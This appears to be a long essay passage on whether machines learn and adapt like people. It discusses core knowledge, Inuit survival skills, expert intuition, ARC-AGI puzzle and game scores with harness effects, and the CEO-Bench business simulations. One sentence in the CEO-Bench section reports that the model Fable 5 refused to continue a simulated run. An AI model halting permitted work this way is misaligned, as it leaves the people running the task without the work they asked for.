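A child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of each. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge offers part of the explanation. It holds that people are born with a small set of systems for thinking about objects, agents, numbers and space. In experiments, babies a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, which suggests they didn't expect it. A child who assumes objects are solid doesn't have to learn this separately for every toy. In terms of the formula above, core knowledge is a helpful bias because it rules out many wrong conclusions that a few examples would allow.

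In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that people also build causal models, which represent what makes things happen. Someone who knows that a lamp needs electricity can predict that it will go out when a fuse blows, even if they have never seen that happen. The paper compared people and machines on Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of practice, a neural network scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. The person could also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, without relearning the game.

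One objection is that the person's training began long before those two hours. An adult player has spent decades handling objects and has probably played other games. Even a five-year-old has been awake for over 20,000 hours. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, link our species' long childhood to its dependence on culture, so childhood may have evolved partly as a training period. Evolution also shaped the brain over millions of generations before any of that experience.

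Evolution can have passed on only a limited amount in this way. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it can hold at most about six billion bits. At the storage rate that Morris and colleagues measured, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model could hold nearly a thousand times as much. The genome therefore has no room for a comparable number of specific patterns. It can hold useful assumptions and a good procedure for learning, though evolution may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find them.

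A child also learns language from far fewer words than a model does. By a common estimate, a 13-year-old has heard or read fewer than 100 million words, while DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens. But the child has seen and touched the things many of those words refer to, and the model has learned about many more subjects.

The objection weakens the Frostbite comparison, because it compared an experienced adult with a network that had no prior knowledge, but there is still evidence that people learn efficiently. A fairer test would use tasks that are new to both and require only knowledge that both have. Chollet based the ARC puzzles on core knowledge for this reason.

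### Knowledge that groups build up

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two well-equipped ships to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them near King William Island. When food ran short, the crew tried to escape on foot, and all of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. In *Culture*, Boyd puts the death toll at 129 and notes that Inuit had raised families in the region for at least 700 years.

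In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use Franklin's expedition to argue against a popular explanation of human success. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others hold that people can live almost anywhere because they reason about cause and effect and so invent the tools each place requires. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had about two years to learn, but did not learn to live off the land.

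The required knowledge was detailed. To catch a seal in winter, an Inuit hunter opened one of its breathing holes in the ice and smelled it to check that it was still in use. The hunter then probed the hole's shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it with snow and laid a bit of down over the gap. When the down moved, the hunter struck with a harpoon whose head detached but stayed tied to a line. Each step is simple once someone has demonstrated it, but a starving crew would have had little time to discover the whole sequence.

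Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He sought out the local Netsilik people and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the passage.

The expeditions differed in other ways too. Franklin's crew was much larger, and lead from tinned food may have poisoned them. Better evidence comes from the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who already knew their surroundings well. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members. Without them, the community could no longer make kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears. People remembered these tools, but for about 40 years nobody managed to recreate them. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

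Reasoning alone is therefore unlikely to explain how people cope. People in a harsh environment rely on a stock of patterns that no individual could have assembled, often without understanding why the patterns work. It can grow because people copy successful methods, improve them a little and pass them on. Reasoning may supply some of the improvements, but each generation can start from the results of earlier ones.

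Language models learn much of the same accumulated knowledge from text. The Polar Inuit case suggests a limit to this, because remembering that kayaks exist is not enough to build one. A model has the same problem with any skill that people teach mainly by demonstration.

### Making the world more regular

People also change the world so that they can handle it with fewer patterns. If every town had its own traffic rules, a driver crossing a country would have to learn hundreds of sets. With a national code, the driver learns only one, and standard signs and road markings make a new junction look like ones the driver already knows. Timetables, contracts and fixed screw sizes similarly reduce variety in other areas of life.

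Institutions help with many of the surprises that remain. Homeowners do not need to know how to fight a fire if they can call a fire service and have an insurer to pay for the damage. Kahneman and Klein observe that engineers and weather forecasters tend to know where their competence ends and who knows more.

These arrangements weaken Chollet's inference from human intelligence that the world is constantly changing. People have spent centuries removing novelty from daily life, even though the world may be full of it. Machines also benefit from this predictability. Kahneman and Klein note that automatic systems outperform people in highly predictable conditions, as on airport shuttle trains, because people sometimes stop paying attention. But people and machines that rely on standard conditions are vulnerable when those conditions disappear, as Waymo's taxis were when San Francisco's traffic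 signals went dark.

### Where experience does not help

In some areas, years of experience produce confidence without skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his 2005 results, highly educated experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

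Experts may fail at long-term forecasting because history is too complex, but also because they learn too late whether a forecast was right, and by then many other things have changed. Kahneman and Klein go further than the evidence when they conclude that complexity makes the task impossible. In later tournaments that Tetlock helped to run, where most questions resolved within a year, some amateurs forecast consistently better than others. This suggests that shorter forecasts involve skill, but it doesn't show whether anyone can forecast decades ahead.

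Although Kahneman studied errors of judgement and Klein studied successful experts, they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players and experienced fire commanders usually meet these conditions. People who pick stocks do not, because any public clue to a share's future value should already have affected its price.

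Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein recount the case of an early 20th-century doctor who often had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. When they fell ill, he became more confident in his intuitions, even though they were worthless.

Even where weak clues exist, people use them inconsistently. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. A researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they weighted each clue the same way every time. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas or other mechanical methods were more accurate than human experts in 63, about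 as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8.

People also apply familiar methods in the wrong place. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten, which comes from subtracting $1 from $1.10. About half the students at leading American universities gave that answer, and up to 90% did at less selective ones. The mistake is much like subtracting Oliver's five small kiwis, although anyone can catch it by adding up the prices.

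Good experts sometimes notice that no familiar pattern fits, an ability Kahneman and Klein consider a sign of real expertise. They give the example of doctors who realise that a case belongs to no category they know and begin to search deliberately for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so people can fail to notice when they should stop trusting a pattern. Firefighters facing a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the building's heat shielding have had no chance to learn the relevant clues.

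### What premise 4 can still claim

Much of human coping is memory, but people hold it in different places and combine it with other means:

| Means of coping | What it relies on | Where it resides |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a position or a fire | Memory of earlier cases | Individual |
| Imagining a response and changing it | A new arrangement of stored parts | Individual |
| Following a simple rule | A stored procedure, sometimes with feedback | Individual or group |
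| Core knowledge | Inborn assumptions | Individual, through inheritance |
| Causal models | Reasoning about cases not yet met | Individual |
| Arctic survival skills | Memory built up over generations | Group |
| Standards and institutions | Changes to the surroundings | Group |

Premise 4 is false if it means that a person can cope alone with anything new. Franklin's crew could not, and political experts do poorly even after a lifetime of study. It is also unfair to compare one machine with the combined achievements of a society, since no individual would pass that test.

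A weaker version of the premise still holds. Individuals can often notice that a familiar response does not fit, change it, and learn a new skill from a few examples or a good teacher. These abilities rely heavily on memory, but they also require changing what is stored or adding to it. By this standard, a machine would have to learn seal hunting from people who already knew how, about as quickly as Amundsen did, but it would not have to invent it.

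## Tests with unfamiliar puzzles and games

Testing people and machines on tasks that are new to both requires inventing tasks and keeping them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Knoop set up, does this with three tests, ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). When Chollet spoke to Patel in June 2024, only ARC-AGI-1 existed, and models did badly on it. By November 2026 the best models had almost perfect scores on all three, and the debate was about how the models had achieved them.

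### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives some typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure. The made-up puzzle below combines these two rules. Dots mark empty cells, and each digit stands for a colour.

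```
Example A           Example B           Test
before   after      before   after      before   after
11...    .....      .....    .....      .333.      ?
1..2.    .....      1..22    .....      .....
.....    11...      1..22    ...22      2...1
.....    1....      .....    ...22      2...1
```

A solver who sees only example A might guess the rule "keep colour 1 and move it down two rows". Example B rules that out, because colour 1 disappears and colour 2 moves down one row. The rule "keep the largest shape and let it fall to the bottom" fits both examples, so the answer to the test is a grid that is empty except for 333 in the middle of the bottom row.

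The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the newest test, explains how this design resists memorisation. The foundation bases official scores on puzzles it keeps private. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object. A lookup table would score nothing, but a system that combines stored parts could do well, since "largest" and "fall" are both familiar ideas. It would have to work out which parts to combine from two or three examples.

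ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

### Scores on the puzzles

Early language models could solve almost none of these puzzles. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet said that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. The winner of a 2020 competition did better with a crude search, solving about 20% by trying out combinations of hand-written steps.

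Two methods raised scores on the ARC puzzles in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the record in that year's competition rose from 33% to 55.5%, and credits test-time training as the breakthrough. In December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on public practice puzzles in the same format, but the scored puzzles were private. Chollet thought o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown.

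ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult a little longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Smaller systems improved too. Entries in the foundation's competitions must run without internet access, so contestants cannot use the big commercial models. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

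When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, it means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from ARC Prize's data that the average tester solved 53% or less. The best models now solve far more of these puzzles than the average person.

### Training on lookalike puzzles

A model can score well on hidden puzzles if it has practised on enough similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could provide this practice. A model invents puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this millions of times would cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that few hidden puzzles would require the model to adapt much.

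The foundation believes that this has happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. Its published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. The test presents grids as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or specify which colour each number stands for. Yet in its reasoning the model used the labels "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour mapping. This is good evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the material helped.

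Researchers at Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million weights from scratch on ARC data, without any ordinary text. Training and producing the answers took about four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Practice on one kind of puzzle was enough for a score close to o3's on ARC-AGI-1, but most of the skill did not carry over to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which take more steps, a pattern Chollet would call local generalisation.

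Search without a neural network can also solve some puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that looks for the shortest rule that fits the examples. The program solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which gives some support to Chollet's proposal to combine search with learned patterns.

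A high score on the puzzles can come from broad ability, heavy practice or clever search, and the score alone does not show which. The foundation designed its third test partly to make practice less useful.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games that people designed for the test. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can also click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

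In the game cd82, for example, the screen shows a container and, at the top left, a small picture. A player who tries the keys finds that one turns the container and another pours or dips paint. The picture is the target, which the player reproduces by turning the container to the right position and then applying the paint. Each of these facts is easy to discover, but the player still has to combine them into a plan. Later levels of a game add new elements to those the player has already learned.

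Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. Practising on the public puzzles had been good preparation for the hidden ones, so the designers gave the hidden games harder mechanics that differed from those in the public games. They also checked the games for overlap. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. They rejected levels that random key presses would beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

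### How the games are scored

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a, the machine earns (h/a)², capped at 1. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%. Thinking between actions doesn't count toward the total.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, divided by 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions for every level, and a machine finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 50 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.04, so its score for the game is

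(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) / 15 = 10.8%.

The human baseline has changed since the launch. In March it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player on each level, so that one unusually efficient run could no longer set the standard. By April the foundation had also raised the maximum score for a level to 115%, so a machine can make up for a slow level with a fast one, but the score for a whole game is still capped at 100%. The launch scores were therefore measured against a stricter human standard than later models' scores, though the difference was small at the time, about half a percentage point according to *ARC-AGI-3 human baseline now means median, not outlier*.

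The launch material also said that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. Otherwise, the game went back to its designer. The 100% figure therefore results from how the foundation chose the games and is a poor measure of how well a typical person plays. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

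momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the foundation chose its measure to guarantee high human scores and to punish any machine that falls short of them. The criticism of the 100% claim is fair, and squaring does make a slow machine look worse. But it cannot explain why models scored below 1%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the foundation's April table, 0.5%. It can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. The models were failing to finish levels, and no other way of counting actions would have hidden that.

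### From below 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness shows the model the screen, a record of recent actions and any notes the model wrote in its replies. It discards the model's private reasoning from before each action. ARC Prize's provider adapter keeps that reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

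The table gives scores on the hidden games:

| Release or test, 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch) | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
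| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports most of the later figures. ARC Prize's results page lists one score per model without naming the harness. When a model's adapter score is known from another source, it matches the score on the page, so the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 very probably comes from the adapter too.

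Other models score far lower. The results page lists Grok 4.7 at 10.05%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%, though the harness is again not given. Muse Spark Open had solved 89% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

### Mistaking new games for old ones

In May 2026, when scores were still below 1%, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs of the public games to find out how the models were failing. AI tools compared each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person checked the findings.

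The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the picture, and scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. In ls20, a game about combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 took the shapes at the top of the screen for the bricks in Breakout and suggested that the object in the middle might be the ball. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, a person who knows Breakout would almost never make this mistake. The resemblance was only visual, but the model then wasted actions testing whether the game worked like Breakout.

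Sometimes a model kept a wrong theory because it happened to work. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines, and a click switches control from one character to the other. Opus 4.7 thought a click teleported the active character. It still finished the first level, in 37 actions, because that level was easy enough for either theory to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

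These runs are close to a textbook case of premise 3. The model based its choices on a stored pattern that roughly fitted the picture on the screen, but the pattern failed because the game had a different structure.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

GPT-6 Astra's runs in September look very different. The model wrote short notes in a code it made up as it played. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the parts of the screen in colours 8 and 10. In another it noted the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and compact. The notes described how the objects in the game behaved, without adding a story about a famous game.

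With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

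Astra needs less experience of a game than a typical successful person does, but two details make the comparison less favourable to it. The testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using few actions, so they had little reason to think hard before pressing a key. The score also doesn't include the cost of Astra's thinking. Its runs with the adapter cost between $17,000 and $24,000 for 55 games, or more than $300 a game, while a tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

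In a separate experiment with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game, it started with a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for guards on patrol, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is program synthesis, an ability that Chollet said in 2024 was missing from language models. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs don't show whether Astra is better than people.

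### How much the harness contributed

Part of the rise in scores came from removing a handicap in the test harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called scandalous for a model that was solving research problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from the record and its own brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history had room for only about 40 screens.

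OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with both kinds of memory restored. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. This 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which some reports compared, come from different sets of games. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

The finding also affects the May study, which used a similar harness. GPT-5.5 kept changing its guess about what kind of game it was playing, from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. A player that forgot all its earlier reasoning might well do the same. Forgetting is a poorer explanation for the mistake about Breakout, which the model could have avoided using only the current screen.

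Some harnesses do supply part of the solution, which is why ARC Prize was cautious about them. A team at Duke University built one around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence in the successful run came from the people who wrote the harness, and their strategies didn't suit BP35.

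The provider adapter contains no such strategies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet, who accepted general settings of this kind as fair as long as nobody developed them for the test and every customer can use them. He was less happy that different companies' models would then run under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were published.

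Astra's results suggest that the adapter helped mainly by letting the model remember its earlier work. In the standard harness, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it was set to reason before each action. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off, so reasoning longer hardly helped.

ARC Prize still believes that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games in the standard harness by writing down what it needs to remember. That is reasonable, but human testers did not have to write things down, because they remembered their own thoughts. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing models with people, though the standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. Scores in the standard harness have also risen, from below 1% to 81.2% in eight months, so the models themselves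 have improved a great deal.

### Whether the models had practised

ARC Prize has said that the games "can't be memorized" because of the hidden set. That is true of each individual game, as long as none has leaked, but a model could still practice on similar games, as seems to have happened with the puzzles. A company could generate thousands of small grid games and train a model to play them, a risk the foundation named in its own paper. ARC Prize does not say in its account of the Astra result whether OpenAI did this.

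The timing fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. The best official score was still below 1% in May and reached 99.9%, with the adapter, by September. Over the same months, the companies' models also improved at programming, mathematics and other long tasks, and this broader improvement could explain much of the rise.

The competition shows that much smaller systems can score well on ARC-AGI-3 when they are built for the test. Contestants run these systems offline. Faisal reports that the start-up Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. Chen came second, 1.40 points behind, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the Fields Model team. Tufa Labs had also won a trial contest in 2025, with 12.58%. It used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, and so explored more efficiently than it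 would have by choosing actions at random.

But even if Astra had practised on similar games, its performance would not be memorisation in the sense of premise 1. The model still had to work out by playing what the keys did in each hidden game and what counted as winning, and it did so in about half the actions that a typical successful player needed. At most, training could have stored a good method for exploring a new grid game, which is to try each key, write down what it does, guess the goal and check the guess.

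It is unclear how well such a method would work on tasks other than grid games. Models like Muse Spark Open were skilled at ARC's puzzles but scored low on its games. OpenAI's post provides a little evidence of wider transfer, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data probably included a lot about the original.

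### Premises 1 and 3 after the games

The strong reading of premise 1, that models only fetch stored patterns, described the May runs fairly well but does not describe Astra's. The new mathematical proofs had already refuted it for mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 extends that refutation to tasks where the model has no textbook, no list of known techniques and, at first, no stated goal.

Premise 3 fits the record better. Models failed when they treated a new game as a form of Breakout, as the premise predicts. The later scores refute a broader version of the premise, that a system that builds everything out of stored parts must also fail.

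In an April paper, the foundation proposed a narrower limit: reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge of the field and a way to check answers exactly, whereas human reasoning "is not bound by domain knowledge". Franklin's expedition shows that the claim about people is too strong, but the claim about models is still plausible. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it very hard, because the games require only core knowledge and a new level appears as soon as the player succeeds.

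ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence. Its games are "deterministic" and "closed-ended", meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that every level has a fixed goal. A player can therefore learn what a key does in a given situation by pressing it once. If a key worked only 60% of the time, a player would need about 100 presses to tell it with any confidence from one that worked half the time. If its effect also changed from week to week, the results of the early presses would be out of date before the player had finished. Mistakes also matter less in these games than they often do elsewhere, because the player can press an undo key or restart freely.

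The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. In September it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Faisal says the new test will focus on the "invention gap", with tasks that can be solved only by creating a new idea. Creating a new idea is harder than learning the rules of an existing game, but it is different from coping with chance or with rules that change.

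## Tests in businesses and changing markets

A business lacks the certainty of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Its owner cannot see how much customers would pay, and the results of a decision may take weeks to appear. Competitors respond, customers' tastes change, and the owner isn't given a list of possible moves.

Random variation in results also slows learning. Suppose new wording for an advert raises a business's average from 28 customers a week to about 31. The weekly count typically varies by about five anyway, so the owner would need about 30 weeks of records with each wording to be reasonably confident that the new one works better.

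In 2026 several groups tested AI agents under such conditions, mostly in simulated companies but sometimes with real money.

### A simulated software company

The most detailed of these tests is CEO-Bench, from researchers at Princeton University. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, an agent runs NovaMind, an invented company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's final cash balance. If the balance falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy.

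The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying adverts and funding research, and it uses them by writing programs. It can also search a database of 19 tables. Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. It never directly sees how satisfied customers are or what they would pay. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. When a bill is due, the customer picks the plan that exceeds this minimum by the most, or cancels if no plan reaches it.

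Rivals also launch products from time to time, and each launch raises the quality customers expect. The increase is partly random and partly depends on the agent's progress. If the agent has improved the product for everyone by 10 points, the next launch cancels out 2 to 5 of those points, or more if the random part is larger. Rivals find it harder to copy improvements aimed at one group of customers. Preferences also drift at different rates in different groups. An economic cycle affects what customers will pay, and the agent sees figures on the economy only after a delay.

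At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the record of the agent's actions and keeps only the agent's instructions and a file of notes. So the agent can use what it learned about its customers in earlier weeks only if that is in the notes or the agent can find it again in the database.

The researchers ran each model three times and published two sets of results. The table shows the main ones, with the later set covering 16 models:

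| | Best run, first results | Best run, later results | Bankruptcies, later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15M | $12.63M | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31M | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8M | $2.40M | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3M | $0.03M | 2 of 3 |
| Fixed-rule program | $15.76M | $15.76M | – |

In the later results, only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with, and every model earned less than a simple program with fixed rules. The best runs also overstate how well the models did. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies, for example, went bankrupt around day 190.

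In the first results, however, three models beat the program. The program earned the same amount both times, which suggests that the agents' runs changed more than the market did. Luck may explain part of the difference, since each figure is the best of only three runs. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 also refused to continue in one run of the first set, and Opus 4.8 handled some of its requests in the other two. It is safer to conclude that the best agents of mid-2026 were very erratic, sometimes doing better than the program and sometimes worse, than that the program beats them.

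### What the fixed program does

The program doesn't use a language model. It offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and never changes the prices. It sells to a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them, $200 a day on general improvements and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all this optional spending. It does no market research, ignores social media, offers no discounts and doesn't negotiate with large companies.

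A few of its rules do respond to events. Each week the program compares the company's computing capacity with recent use and raises or lowers capacity by at most one step. It also spends more on support as the number of subscribers grows. These rules use feedback, so they work without a forecast. Keeping everything else fixed also keeps the program from reacting to noise, which is one reason simple rules can outperform elaborate ones.

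The researchers chose the settings using knowledge that the agents lacked. They ran 24 combinations of prices, target groups, spending levels and cash limits for the full 500 days each, and kept the best. These runs used the same random seed (the number that determines a simulator's chance events) as the agents' runs. The researchers also used the simulator's own table to have the program advertise in the best channel for its customers, whereas an agent had to work out the best channel from sales data while its money was running down.

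This result counts against a simple reading of premise 3, that a system that only reapplies stored patterns fails in situations they don't cover. A strategy that hardly changed still made a large profit in a market that kept changing. Change in the world harms a stored strategy only if it affects something the strategy depends on. But the researchers, rather than the program, found the strategy by trying out 24 companies in the same market, which no real founder can do. The result also doesn't show how well those settings would work in a different market.

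The program also missed most of the available business. The researchers roughly estimate that the best strategy could end with $2.2 billion, about 140 times the program's result. Their calculation assumes that all 26 groups sign up quickly and stay, then cuts the total by about half to allow for delays and other difficulties. Perhaps no agent could get close to that figure, but a program that sells to only one group cannot find the other 25.

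### How the better agents adapted

The better agents discovered on their own some of what the researchers had built into the program. The program spends 97% of its development money on improvements for its chosen group. Fable 5 spent 88% on improvements for particular groups and Opus 4.8 spent 51%, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. Random choice would put 20% of advertising money into the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in more than that, while Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro put in less.

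The models also wrote programs to analyse the market. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its subscribers by plan and joining date and calculated the cancellation rate in each group. The rates ranged from 2.9% to 100%, and it used them to forecast the next week's income. On day 469, Fable 5 calculated its final cash under several assumed renewal rates, from 40% to 90%. This is adaptation in the full sense, because nobody had told either model how these customers behaved, and each found regularities in their behaviour and acted on them.

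Fable 5 kept revising its plans until late in the run. Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting costs and waiting, and its best run ended with about $71,000. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became passive once it had built up some cash, and it had no customers left by the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Winding a company down can be sensible when only the final cash counts, but doing it halfway through looks like weak long-range planning because it gives up many months of possible income.

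In a further experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier when the researchers removed the rival, which showed that change was part of the difficulty. They also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and in the later results no model finished above its starting balance. They took this as a sign that models plan badly even over short periods, but the evidence is weak because investments in this market pay off slowly. In Fable 5's best 500-day run, cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 before it began to grow.

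### Dishonest clients and bad loans

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler kind of adaptation. Agents start with $200,000 and run a simulated company for a year by accepting contracts from clients. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After an agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet, and missing it costs the agent 35% of the advertised fee. These clients offer good money, and the agent can identify them only by their record of failed jobs.

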